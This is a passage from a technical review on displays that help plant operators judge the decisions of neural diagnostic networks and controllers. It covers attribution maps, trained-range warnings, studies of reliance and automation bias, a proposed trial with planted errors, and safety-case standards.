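Here $R_p$ is the relevance of reading $p$. Each component $c$ gets a score equal to the highest relevance among its readings, and the program adds up the component scores along each branch $B$. Only components in the branch with the highest total appear on a map of the plant, with larger red markers for higher scores. Operators can click on a component to see trends in its most relevant readings.

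For a leaking steam generator tube, the raw scores pointed to the steam generator, a feedwater heater and the essential service water system. After the filter removed the service water system, the scores pointed to the steam generator, the heater and the pressuriser. These make sense physically, because the leak takes water from the reactor's coolant loop, and the pressuriser controls the pressure in that loop.

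But the display is easier to understand partly because it leaves out something the network may have used. The service water system also scored highly for a loss of condenser vacuum, and the filter removed it again. Shin and colleagues concede that the system may have been relevant to the network's diagnosis. If the network relies on the same system for two such different events, it may have learned a quirk of the simulator, and an engineer should check for this before anyone uses the network in a plant.

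When the diagnosis is wrong, the program uses the wrong event's tree. The filtered map therefore still fits the diagnosis, as Koo and colleagues' maps do, and could hide the components the operator needs to see to notice the mistake.

Another problem is that adding up scores favours long branches. Suppose one branch has two components scoring 0.9 and 0.8, and another has five scoring 0.4 each, not counting the components they share. The totals are 1.7 and 2.0, so the map shows the five weak components and hides the two strong ones. Averaging would remove this bias but would favour short branches.

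To test the scores, the researchers replaced the ten most relevant readings with normal values, one after another, and measured how much the network's performance fell. The area under the resulting curve was 9.38, compared with 9.60 and 9.96 for two other attribution methods. A lower area is better, so the readings this method chose mattered more to the network than those the other two chose. But if the curve shows accuracy, the highest possible area is 10, so the network was still right about 94 percent of the time on average as the readings were replaced. The test used the scores before filtering, so it doesn't show whether the map is faithful. Shin and colleagues leave usability tests for later.

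### Several candidate diagnoses on one screen

In their presentation, Cho and Lee, whose group also worked on the plant map, describe a larger display that includes the map. Three programs supply most of the display's information. One checks whether operators can trust the symptoms, another finds the most likely abnormal state, and the third predicts how urgent the situation is.

The screen shows the most likely diagnosis in a yellow panel, with the number of the matching procedure. Clicking it opens a list of other possible diagnoses with their confidence levels, and if the operator chooses one, the rest of the screen changes to match. Other panels show the predicted time before a shutdown, the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, and the procedure's entry conditions, each marked true or false. Selecting any item brings up its readings and trends on the same screen.

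The entry conditions are probably the most useful check, because they come from a written procedure and not from the network. If the network diagnoses a condenser problem but only one of four entry conditions is true, the operator has a good reason to doubt the diagnosis. A faulty sensor could affect both the diagnosis and the entry conditions, so the same panel lists any signal that fails validation. The list is empty when no signal has failed, but it could look the same if the validation program had stopped running.

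Seeing several candidate diagnoses should discourage operators from accepting the first one, but operators have to click to see the others. Someone in a hurry will see only one diagnosis, in a yellow panel. It would be safer to show the second candidate automatically whenever its confidence is close to the first's.

The confidence levels also don't help with an event that the network wasn't trained on. Such a network usually divides 100 percent among the events it was trained on, so a new event could produce three plausible candidates that are all wrong. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably outside their training data, but none of their panels shows the operator whether the plant is in the trained range. They have built the interface but not yet tested it with operators.

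### Designing with operators

The European research project EXPLAIN, which ran from May 2022 to April 2025, developed displays for pulp mills, power plants and mineral processing, among others. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, recommends studying the operators' work, then building a prototype, testing it with them and repeating the cycle. Designers write each need as a question an operator might ask. For example, "How certain is the model?" leads to an uncertainty band on the forecast, and "Has it happened before?" leads to a search for past cases.

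Operators found it helpful that the project's dashboard for flotation, a process that separates minerals with air bubbles, showed strategies that had worked in similar situations. But some were confused because the old trends lay on top of the current ones. Operators also differed in how well they understood the uncertainty band. Putting the old trends in a separate chart might have prevented the confusion, but understanding the uncertainty band probably requires training or a written explanation on the screen.

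The engineering company ABB and the German power company LEAG developed a power plant dashboard that shows a counterfactual, the trend a signal should have followed, beside the trend it did follow. Operators previously had to make this comparison by hand, and most considered the feature very helpful. They also liked seeing past cases linked to logbook entries, because the logbook might suggest a solution. They wanted to open the dashboard when they needed it rather than have it always on view, and they wanted the AI to raise alerts but leave the decisions to them.

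The "normal" trend isn't a safe target for the operator, and neither are the reactor temperatures in Bhakte and Srinivasan's display. Forcing one signal back to normal could hide the fault.

Operators can also help decide what to build, an approach called participatory design. In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) worked with 12 operators at a pulp mill where a network forecasts how much lignin will remain in the pulp. The operators currently adjust the cooking process and wait several hours to see the effect, and one said that they "guess a lot."

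The researchers first suggested that operators help improve the network by rating its forecasts. The operators objected that they would soon tire of this because they got nothing in return. During the first workshop, they and the researchers came up with a graph on which an operator can place a planned adjustment, or an outside influence such as wet wood chips, and see the forecast change. Three operators who hadn't joined the earlier sessions tried a clickable mock-up from their control room and were generally positive about it.

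The graph could mislead operators in two ways. The forecast covers only 90 minutes, so if an adjustment takes hours to work, the graph will miss much of its effect. The network also learns from records of adjustments that operators made for a reason. If they usually cooked difficult wood for longer, the records may link longer cooking with more lignin, even though longer cooking removes lignin. A network trained on these records could make good forecasts in ordinary running but predict the wrong direction of change when an operator tries a new adjustment. Engineers would need to test the graph against a simulator or planned changes in the mill before operators relied on it.

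### Four displays for hidden-layer information

None of these interfaces shows operators what a hidden layer contains, although the nuclear ones calculate attribution scores through the hidden layers. Four types of display could show operators a hidden layer's contents, each helping to answer a different question.

| Display | Question it answers | What the operator can check it against | Status |
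|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-range indicator | Has the network learned from conditions like these? | Current readings and recent changes to the feed or equipment | Available for one type of network since at least 1993; missing from the screens above |
| Similar past episodes | When did the network last respond to the plant like this, and what happened next? | Sensor records and the logbook | Built in prototypes; finding episodes by activations is a proposal |
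| Probe reading | Has the network read this quantity correctly? | The instrument, a second instrument or a laboratory sample | Proposal only |
| Disagreement warning | Do two ways of judging this decision agree? | The plant's next readings | Built as a prototype with a simulator; hidden-layer versions for operators are a proposal |

The trained-range indicator is an old idea. Bartal, Lin and Uhrig, in *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ*, argue that a network for nuclear operators should answer "don't know" when it meets an event unlike those it has learned. Standard multilayer networks, they note, have no measure of how close new data are to the training data. A 1993 set of slides about a tool for process plants, Greg Stanley and Associates' *Neural Nets For Fault Diagnosis* (1993), recommends a type that can give this warning, the radial basis function network. Each of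 its hidden units usually responds only to inputs near its own centre $c_j$:

$$h_j = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-c_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If every activation is below about 0.01, the plant's state is at least three widths $\sigma$ from every centre, and the screen can show a warning. Networks without such centres need a separate monitor to trigger this warning.

An operator who sees the warning will probably check whether any reading is outside its usual range. This check isn't enough, because separate limits for each variable often overstate the region where a network's output is valid, as the patent *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check* points out. The display should therefore name any unusual combination of readings, for example "temperature very low for this pressure". The display can also mislead when it shows no warning. In state D of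 the toy controller, where the feed has collapsed, an indicator that uses only the hidden layer shows conditions as familiar. A green light would make this worse, since many people would take it to mean that the command is correct.

Past episodes give operators something more concrete to examine. A program would compare the current activations with stored ones and show, say, the three closest episodes, with what the controller did and how the plant responded over the next hour. But in state D, it would find episodes in which the column was slightly cold, the feed was normal and adding steam worked well, so the operator would see three successes that appear to support a bad move. Listing each episode's largest differences from the current state would reveal the problem, for example "feed then: normal; feed now: six standard deviations low".

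A second search using the sensor readings would also help. If the episodes with similar activations have very different readings, the network treats different conditions as the same. That may be harmless, as with outdoor temperature, or dangerous, as with the missing feed. An operator can judge which without knowing about hidden layers.

Operators may mistake a probe reading for a reading from another instrument. Suppose two thermometers on a column show 85 °C and 78 °C, and the probe shows 78 °C. An operator might trust 78 °C because two of the three readings agree. But if the network gets its temperature from the second thermometer, the probe is only repeating that thermometer's value, and 85 °C may be correct. The screen should label the number "temperature as read by the network", show it apart from the instrument readings and give the probe's usual error. If that error is 2 °C, a 1 °C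 gap between the probe and a thermometer could be probe error alone, so it would be reasonable to show the probe reading only when the gap is much larger.

An early working example of the disagreement warning is D'Souza's (2006) advisory system, in which neural networks diagnose an event in a nuclear plant and an independently developed simulator then reproduces it. If the simulated readings match the real ones, the system gives the diagnosis high confidence. A poor match suggests an event that the networks weren't trained on. In tests, the system identified a range of standard events. The check used no hidden-layer information, but a controller's display could compare a probe's reading of the future temperature with the simulator's forecast in the same way.

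Agreement between the network and the simulator means little if they share the same sensors or training data, as with two monitors on one hidden layer. When their forecasts differ, the simulator may be wrong. If the real heat exchangers have fouled and nobody has updated the simulator, its forecasts will keep differing from the network's even when the network is right. The screen should show both forecasts so that the operator can see which one the plant follows.

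### The operator's screen and the engineer's screen

An operator has to judge the network's individual decisions during the shift, and can accept them, override them or call for help. Engineers want to know whether the network behaves well across thousands of cases, and they can take weeks to find out and then retrain it, so they need much of the information that an operator's display leaves out.

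The counterfactual dashboard in *XAIProcessLens* (Manca, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) belongs on the engineer's screen, not the operator's. Manca and colleagues describe it as an offline tool for machine-learning engineers and data scientists. It analyses a network that identifies which of 14 phases a chemical batch is in, using five process variables over 20 minutes. Engineers can see which variables matter overall, which ones separate any two phases, and what change to a particular example would make the network choose a different phase. The last function helps engineers find weaknesses by deliberately trying to confuse the network, which an operator doesn't need to do during a batch.

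The two screens should still share their records. When the plant map hides the service water system, the program could save the full scores and add a small note that it has left out one contributing system. Operators can also send information to engineers. Hashmati and colleagues let operators mark a forecast as higher or lower than expected, attach the relevant sensors and add a comment. An engineer can then look up what the network computed at that moment.

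The EXPLAIN Project found that operators often don't separate the network from the program that explains it. An odd explanation may make them distrust a good diagnosis, or a convincing one may lead them to accept a bad diagnosis. If they report only that "the AI was wrong", an engineer needs a record of both the diagnosis and the explanation to find out which part failed.

### Colours and percentages

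A figure of 80 percent on the screen could be the network's confidence in a diagnosis, the share of the relevance that belongs to one system, or a measure of how unusual the plant's condition is. Operators can't use the number unless they know which. If it's meant to be the chance that the diagnosis is right, engineers can test it by counting how many diagnoses were correct in past cases where the screen showed about 80 percent. If only 60 out of 100 were correct, the engineers should correct the scale before anyone relies on it.

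The size of a marker can mislead in the same way. Shin and colleagues rescale their relevance scores so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. If they do this separately for each diagnosis, as their description suggests, some reading always scores 1, even when the network's output for that diagnosis was barely higher than for the next one. An operator can then use the markers to compare components within one diagnosis, but not to judge how strong the evidence is.

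Colours already have meanings in a control room. Cho and Lee use red, orange and yellow for systems with high, medium and low contributions to the diagnosis. They also use yellow for the panel with the main result. A red system may be working well, but an operator used to red alarms could easily send somebody to inspect it first. Shades of blue would avoid this confusion, provided the plant doesn't use blue for something else.

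Each warning also needs a response. According to *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a plant must define the action an operator should take and the time allowed for it. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, which summarises the British alarm guide EEMUA 191, adds that the written response to a safety-related alarm should be simple, obvious and always the same. These rules would also make hidden-layer warnings more useful, even though they aren't safety alarms. Here are some made-up examples for a controller that adjusts a column's steam valve.

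| Message | Stated meaning | Stated response |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow lower than in any training record | The network has no experience of a feed this low | Confirm the flow within two minutes; if it is real, switch the steam valve to manual |
| Network reads 78 °C; instruments show 85 °C | The network has probably misread the temperature | Compare the thermometers; if they agree, switch to manual and call the control engineer |
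| Temperature forecasts differ by 7 °C | The network or the simulator is wrong | Watch the temperature for ten minutes; switch to manual if it approaches a limit |

Filling in the last column, the operator's response, helps decide what belongs on the screen. Nobody could write a sensible operator response to "Unit 47 unusually active", even if it is true, so it should go in the engineer's log. "Conditions unfamiliar, use caution" isn't much better, because the operator still wouldn't know which instrument to check or when to take over from the controller.

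## Do explanations help operators judge decisions?

Operators may like a display that doesn't help them spot a bad valve move, so it matters what a study of explanations measures. Some studies measure whether people like an explanation, some whether they understand what the network is doing, and a few whether they accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. An operator in charge of a neural controller needs this last ability, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

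### Measuring appropriate reliance

A common method is to ask people to decide twice, once before and once after they see the network's output. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who protect drones from intruders, records how often they agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Because neither number shows whether agreeing was wise, the study also uses two ratios:

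$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the advice wrong}}$$

RAIR measures justified reliance on the AI, and RSR measures justified reliance on oneself. To see why both are necessary, suppose operators in a simulator disagree with a network on 40 moves and the network is right on 25 of them.

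| | Command only | Command with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the network was right | 15 of 25 (RAIR 0.60) | 22 of 25 (RAIR 0.88) |
| Held firm when the network was wrong | 12 of 15 (RSR 0.80) | 6 of 15 (RSR 0.40) |
| Right decisions in total | 27 | 28 |

With the explanation, the operators accept nine of the network's 15 mistakes instead of three. It has made them more willing to agree with the network, whether or not the network is right. Reporting only accuracy would hide this problem, because accuracy rises slightly.

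### Operators in a mine, a pulp mill and a power plant

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, interviewed 14 control-room operators, eight from copper mining and six from pulp production. The operators tried a dashboard for a network that forecasts copper recovery in one plant and pulp quality in the other. The network, a temporal fusion transformer, calculates a weight for each variable and an attention score for each past time step as it makes its forecast. The dashboard showed these weights and scores, which come from inside the network but are not hidden-layer activations.

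Most operators did not understand the table of weights at first glance. It did help them decide which sensors to look at first, but those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important variable had caused the forecast to change. Some pulp operators were puzzled that Kappa, the measure of pulp quality, was important for forecasting Kappa. The latest value is usually a good guide to the next one, but this does not explain why the pulp is changing. The flotation operators also did not understand why the day of the month was listed.

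More seriously, most participants in both plants thought the network would adjust the important variables itself to improve the results, when it could only forecast. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators were drawing on their experience with automatic control functions, which do act on the process. An operator who believes the network will correct a problem may wait for it to do so.

The dashboard also used ranges to show how precise past forecasts had been. Some operators mistook these ranges for limits that the process should stay within. Even after the researchers corrected this misunderstanding, operators generally didn't use the ranges to judge the forecast.

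Zhang and colleagues also argue that an explanation builds trust when it names the variables operators consider essential, even if the network does not rely on those variables. They think such explanations give operators a basis for judging the forecasts. But this seems more likely to create misplaced trust, because operators would be judging the network by reasoning it did not use.

Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested understanding more directly with the same 14 operators in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*. They covered the network's forecast and asked each operator to predict it from the explanations. Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators used the explanations to do this. (These group sizes don't match the six and eight given elsewhere in the paper.) The others looked at the sensors they normally rely on, and all eight flotation operators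 struggled because the dashboard left some of those sensors out. The attention scores mostly repeated what the table of weights showed.

Brorsson and colleagues recognise that, when the forecast is good, an operator who predicts the process well will also predict the forecast, even without understanding the network. They therefore recommend including forecasts that turned out wrong in the test. Neither paper reports whether operators accepted good forecasts and rejected bad ones, so the trial provides evidence only about liking and understanding.

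In September 2023, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues evaluated the ABB and LEAG anomaly dashboard by interviewing five operators for about 15 minutes each (*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*). They asked the operators to rate each part of the screen from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The operators gave the highest rating to a chart of the signals that contributed most to an anomaly, because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. The network is trained to reproduce normal readings. The chart shows the difference between each signal's real value and the network's reproduction of it, so it uses the network's inputs and outputs but not its hidden layers.

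The dashboard is supposed to help operators tell a real anomaly from a false one, but the interviews didn't test whether it does. They show only that five operators liked it, and even that evidence is weak because the designers conducted the interviews. The operators also worried that if a button let them reject an anomaly, a few "chronic dissenters" might always press it, and the system would learn to hide real problems.

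These results are consistent with a broader criticism in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) that attribution scores such as SHAP make sense to data scientists but are "rarely actionable" for factory-floor operators.

### Advice in a simulated control room

Researchers can use simulators to measure what people do with advice. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students with an average age of 25, to handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They split the participants into four groups. The second group had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected a fault early, described its possible consequences and listed the steps to recover. The analysis covers 87 participants. The table compares the third and fourth groups.

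| Fault | First reaction | Number of alarms | Outcome for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Faster with AI | Fewer with AI | No clear difference |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Faster with AI | Fewer with AI | Better with AI |
| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The AI system helped with the two simpler faults, but in the alarm flood its only significant effect was that participants acknowledged more alarms. Prioritising the alarms, a much simpler measure, seemed to reduce errors in the flood. That result could be due to chance, because the researchers ran about 30 tests on each pair of groups and don't report correcting for the number of tests.

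The trial measured performance, and participants received the advice and the reasons for it together. The trial doesn't show whether the reasons helped or whether participants would have rejected bad advice.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator and three faults, so the two papers probably share participants. The analysis covered 47 people, about half of whom had AI support. This support included exact settings, such as a valve opening, suggested by a deep reinforcement learning agent. The setup is very close to a neural controller in advisory mode, although the participants were students, not operators.

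People with AI support reacted faster, followed the operating guidelines more accurately and reported less workload. But they scored lower on questionnaires about situation awareness, which is knowing what the plant is doing and what it is likely to do next. According to the paper's abstract, awareness increased, but the results don't support this. Eye tracking during the nitrogen fault showed that they looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedure. In the alarm flood, their accuracy fell and their reported workload rose.

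Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's suggestions as optimal and counted any departure from them as an error. A participant who correctly rejected a bad suggestion would have scored badly, so the trial can't measure appropriate reliance. It does show that the trust participants report is a poor substitute for measuring reliance. One participant who ignored the advice and failed gave the AI a higher trust score than another who followed it and recovered quickly.

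*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three studies that tested a different kind of explanation with licensed crews on full-scope nuclear simulators, which reproduce a complete control room. In the first two, the displays showed what the plant's interlocks, controllers and automatic programs were doing, which appeared to improve performance. The paper contrasts these results with the third study, in which automation carried out whole procedures and reported through separate displays. The benefit may not extend to automation that takes over larger tasks.

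Lau, Jamieson and colleagues ran another simulator study with licensed nuclear operators and found a marked advantage for ecological displays (*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*). These displays show the physical relationships that govern the plant, such as whether the mass flowing into a vessel matches the mass flowing out.

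Both sets of displays describe things that engineers know exactly, such as the logic of an interlock or the conservation of mass. An explanation of a neural network is usually an approximation, so the same success is less certain. None of these plant and simulator trials gave operators a signal taken from a hidden layer's activations, such as a probe reading or a calculated warning.

### When the advice is wrong

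Researchers outside plants have tested how people respond when an AI is wrong, and the clearest figures come from medicine. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects several of them for an argument about nuclear safety reviews. In a randomised study across 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

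A plant that judged its controller's display by average performance could miss such harm. Suppose an aid behaved like the accurate model in nine cases out of ten and like the biased model in the tenth. Based on the biased model's results without explanations, overall accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 to 2.8 points, even though people would do much worse in the tenth case than they would without the aid.

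Explanations can increase the harm from wrong advice. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* also cites earlier evidence that explaining each case raises reliance on advice even when it is incorrect. Its own main result, given in the title, is more favourable but applies to correct advice.

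Other experiments found clear benefits. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that the median error rate in a manufacturing task was five times lower with explainable AI than with AI that gave no explanation. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* tested the diagnosis of spacecraft faults, which resembles work in a control room. Participants did much worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but more advanced explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. Both studies measured how well people did the task, and the spacecraft study also measured trust, satisfaction and reliance on the AI's recommendations.

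Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks rather than creative ones. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed both.

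This is awkward for plants like Yokkaichi, where the controller usually does better than the operators did. Their judgement is valuable mainly in the few cases where they have information the controller lacks, for example that a thermometer has failed.

### Why some explanations work

One plausible reason for these mixed results is that an explanation helps when using it to check an answer takes less effort than working out the answer oneself. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from an AI. In difficult mazes, showing the AI's route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. Tracing a route to see whether it hits a wall is much easier than searching the maze. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and people also relied on the AI less blindly when more money was at stake.

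The same reasoning can be written as a rule for an operator who is wondering whether to check a move. Let $p$ be the chance that the move is bad, $L$ the loss if it is, $d$ the share of bad moves that the check catches and $c$ the cost of checking. The check is worth making when

$$c < p\,d\,L$$

Suppose a bad move does as much harm as losing an hour of the operator's time, and one in 20 of the moves that puzzle the operator is bad. If the operator accepts every puzzling move, the average harm is equivalent to losing three minutes per move. These figures, for three ways of checking, are made up.

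| Check | Time needed | Share of bad moves caught | Average loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the right move from scratch | 10 minutes | 100% | 3 minutes |
| Study a chart of attribution scores | 5 minutes | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| Compare the feed with its lowest value in training | 30 seconds | 40% | 1.2 minutes |

Only the last check saves more time than it takes, although it catches the fewest bad moves. It is reasonable for an operator to skip the attribution chart, because reading it takes more time than it saves. The calculation changes if a bad move could damage equipment. If $L$ were ten hours, even working out the move from scratch would be worthwhile, provided there was time.

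An explanation also has to point to evidence that doesn't come from the network. If the explanation is that the network is adding steam because the column is cold, the operator can check whether the column is cold, which is quick when there is a second thermometer. But checking whether two points of steam is the right amount requires solving the control problem again, and an attribution score of +2 for temperature doesn't make that easier.

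This may explain why the manufacturing result was so good. Inspectors can often see whether a part has a defect by looking at it, so an explanation that shows them where to look makes checking easy. The feature weights at the pulp mill also pointed operators to certain sensors, but knowing that the network relied on Kappa didn't help them judge whether its forecast was right.

Hidden-layer signals also vary in how easily operators can check them. If a probe reads 78 °C while the instruments show 85 °C, an operator can check another thermometer in seconds. To check a forecast, the operator has to wait and see what the plant does. A position on a map of plant states gives the operator nothing to compare it with.

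The maze experiments give only partial evidence about plants. Everyone can recognise a maze's exit, but nobody can see at a glance whether a column would have done better with less steam. People in a short experiment also haven't spent years watching the same AI succeed.

### Automation bias and lost practice

Years of success make checking seem less worthwhile. In the example above, suppose the controller improves until only one puzzling move in 1,000 is bad. Accepting every move then loses less than four seconds per move on average, so even the 30-second check takes more time than it saves. Operators can learn from experience, without doing this calculation, that checking is usually a waste of time. Stein calls this learned carelessness and warns that it can leave people unprepared for the rare serious error.

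It is one route to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. Stein distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the system gave no warning. This could happen in state D of the toy controller, where the feed has collapsed but the hidden layer looks normal, if an operator sees no alert from a runtime monitor and assumes that the controller is working well. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it.

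In several medical studies that Stein cites, 6 to 11 percent of consultations with an automated aid led clinicians to change a right answer to a wrong one. Pilots in a flight simulator shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they wouldn't. This mismatch is a good reason not to rely on interviews in which operators say they would always check the AI.

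Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. A second operator may not help much either, because teams in one experiment were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had missed. People who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds. All this evidence comes from other fields, and Stein is mainly concerned with experts who review safety documents over months, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain.

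Workload and time pressure make checking harder, and in a control room they tend to rise together. In the formaldehyde simulator, for example, participants were busiest in the alarm flood scenario, and the AI support helped least there.

Automation can also weaken the skills that operators need to check decisions. Someone who joins the control room at Yokkaichi now may never have run the column by hand, and will find it harder to recognise a bad move or to take over after rejecting one. A new operator could also learn the wrong lessons from the screen. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) describes an imaginary student who learns architectural styles from an AI that names every style correctly but gives incorrect reasons. The student later fails the exam. In a plant, the equivalent would be a correct diagnosis with a misleading list of sensors.

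Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias more when it exposes people to deliberate automation failures than when it only warns them that failures are possible. Stein also recommends regular work without the AI and, for important decisions in a safety review, an independent judgement before the reviewer sees the AI's output. Operators can't make an independent judgement before every valve move, but they could do so in simulator training and in advisory mode.

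### An experiment with planted errors

A trial could test hidden-layer signals directly by planting errors in a simulated neural controller and recording which moves operators accept. Researchers could score those decisions by simulating each alternative and comparing the outcomes. They would need to decide beforehand how much worse than the best alternative a move must be to count as bad.

The trial should include good moves that look strange as well as bad moves that look ordinary. Otherwise, an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting every unusual move. The following situations might be suitable for a distillation column.

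| Situation | Controller's move | Right response | Likely effect of hidden-layer signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network misreads a correct temperature | Adds too much steam | Reject | Helpful if a probe shows the misreading |
| Only thermometer drifts | Adds steam to a column that isn't cold | Reject | Little help, since the probe repeats the wrong value |
| Feed collapses and the network ignores it | Adds steam | Reject | Harmful if the activations look familiar |
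| New feed that the network handles well | Changes the steam in an unusual way | Accept | Harmful if a warning makes operators reject it |
| Familiar conditions | Moves two valves in an unexpected but efficient way | Accept | Helpful if similar past episodes went well |

Studies should score these situations separately, because a display could help in the first and do harm in the third while the average score hardly changed.

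Four displays would be enough for a fair comparison. The first shows only the command, the sensor readings and a forecast. The second adds a check for unusual readings or combinations of readings. The third also adds hidden-layer signals, such as a probe reading, a trained-range indicator and similar past episodes. The fourth looks the same as the third, but takes its hidden-layer signals from unrelated moments. If operators accept more moves with the fourth display too, the mere presence of an explanation is persuading them. Researchers should tell all participants beforehand that some of the signals may be wrong.

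Researchers would mainly measure the share of bad moves that operators reject, the share of good moves they accept, and the time they take. In a separate part of the trial, run in advisory mode, operators could make their own choice before seeing the network's, so that researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR. Half of the situations should include a flood of alarms. A final session without the controller would show whether operators can still run the column themselves.

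Such a trial would have to be much larger than the plant studies so far. Suppose operators reject 60 percent of bad moves with the second display, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 75 percent with the third. By the usual statistical standards (5 percent significance and 80 percent power), they would need about 152 bad moves per display if every decision were independent. But one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. If each operator judges eight bad moves among 80, and the correlation between those decisions is 0.2, the required number grows by a factor of

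$$1 + (8-1)\times 0.2 = 2.4$$

to about 365 bad moves, or 46 operators per display. Four displays would then need 184 people, twice as many as the formaldehyde study. Having each operator use all four displays in a varied order would reduce this number, though what they learned from one display might affect how they used the next.

Few plants could spare so many operators for a trial. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dealt with this problem in its research on control-room tasks by running three large experiments with novices, then testing the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. A trial of hidden-layer signals could similarly start with engineering students, then repeat the most important comparisons with experienced operators.

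Bad moves would still be far more common in the trial than in a plant. With one bad move in ten, operators would learn to be suspicious, so they would probably do better than they would at work. Planting a few bad moves in ordinary simulator training over several months would give a more realistic figure, although collecting enough of them would take much longer.

The comparison between the second and third displays matters most. If operators judge moves no better with the hidden-layer signals than with the check on the readings alone, those signals should be shown only on the engineer's screen.

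## How much can a safety case rest on an explanation?

A display can help operators without protecting the plant well enough. If hidden-layer signals led operators to reject 75 percent of bad moves instead of 60 percent, a quarter would still reach the valves. Whether a plant can tolerate that depends on how much harm a bad move can do and on what else would stop it. Engineers set this out in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place.

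Safety cases for plants often rely on IEC 61508, the main international standard on functional safety, which is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. An example of such a system is a trip that closes a steam valve when the liquid in a column runs low. The standard grades these protections by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a protection that is needed only occasionally, SIL 1 means that it fails fewer than one in 10 times when needed. The limit is one in 100 for SIL 2, one in 1,000 for SIL 3 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4. Such failure rates are hard to establish for software, so the standard prescribes software development techniques instead.

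### Explaining behaviour and explaining quality

The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), from the Japanese research institute AIST, distinguishes two meanings of "explainable". Explaining a system's behaviour means describing how it gets from its inputs to its output. Explaining its quality means giving people grounds for using it with confidence, such as which conditions the developers analysed, what data they collected, how they tested the system and how they will notice if it gets worse. The guideline treats explaining quality as the whole purpose of quality management, and explaining behaviour as one possible means to that end.

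AIST accepts that engineers could probably analyse a fully explained network as they would an ordinary program, and that a simple structure may produce fewer surprises. But ordinary programs are often unreliable in complicated environments, even though engineers could in principle explain their logic completely.

Anyone can work out the toy controller's command by hand, yet in state D, where the feed has collapsed, it still adds steam. The formula completely explains that move, but the move is still bad. To explain the controller's quality, engineers would have to show what it did across the feed rates the column might receive, including none at all. Such policy probing would have exposed the fault. For the Yokkaichi controller, Yokogawa describes a simulator, a period of advice and 35 days of direct control. These are evidence of the controller's quality, but they don't explain any single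 valve move.

AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン*, the fourth and newest edition of the guideline, was published in Japanese in December 2023 and keeps the distinction. In August 2026, AIST still listed the English translation as "to be published". The edition also still describes explainable AI as a subject of research, not yet stable enough to be a required means of achieving quality. This assessment is almost three years old, but the two attribution methods that pointed to different parts of the Tennessee Eastman plant in 2026 suggest that it still holds for diagnosis.

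A limit on the guideline's scope matters more for controllers. AIST excludes problems for which the developers can't supply the right answer, such as a game-playing program that is stronger than they are. A controller that finds valve moves no operator would have thought of poses much the same problem. AIST thinks its ideas can still apply to a machine trained by reinforcement learning if the developers can clearly identify actions it must never take. Engineers could then argue that a controller avoids forbidden moves, but they would have no known right answers to support an argument that it chose the best move.

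### Credit for having a person in the way

The plant-safety guideline from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes builds on AIST's first edition. It gives each trained component an AI safety level (AISL) based on how much harm a wrong output could cause and on "avoidability by humans". Avoidability has three grades, which depend on whether the output goes straight to the plant, takes effect only after a person confirms it, or only gives a person extra information for their own decision. The table simplifies the council's criteria.

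| Possible harm | Straight to the plant | A person confirms | Extra information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or damage of 100 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
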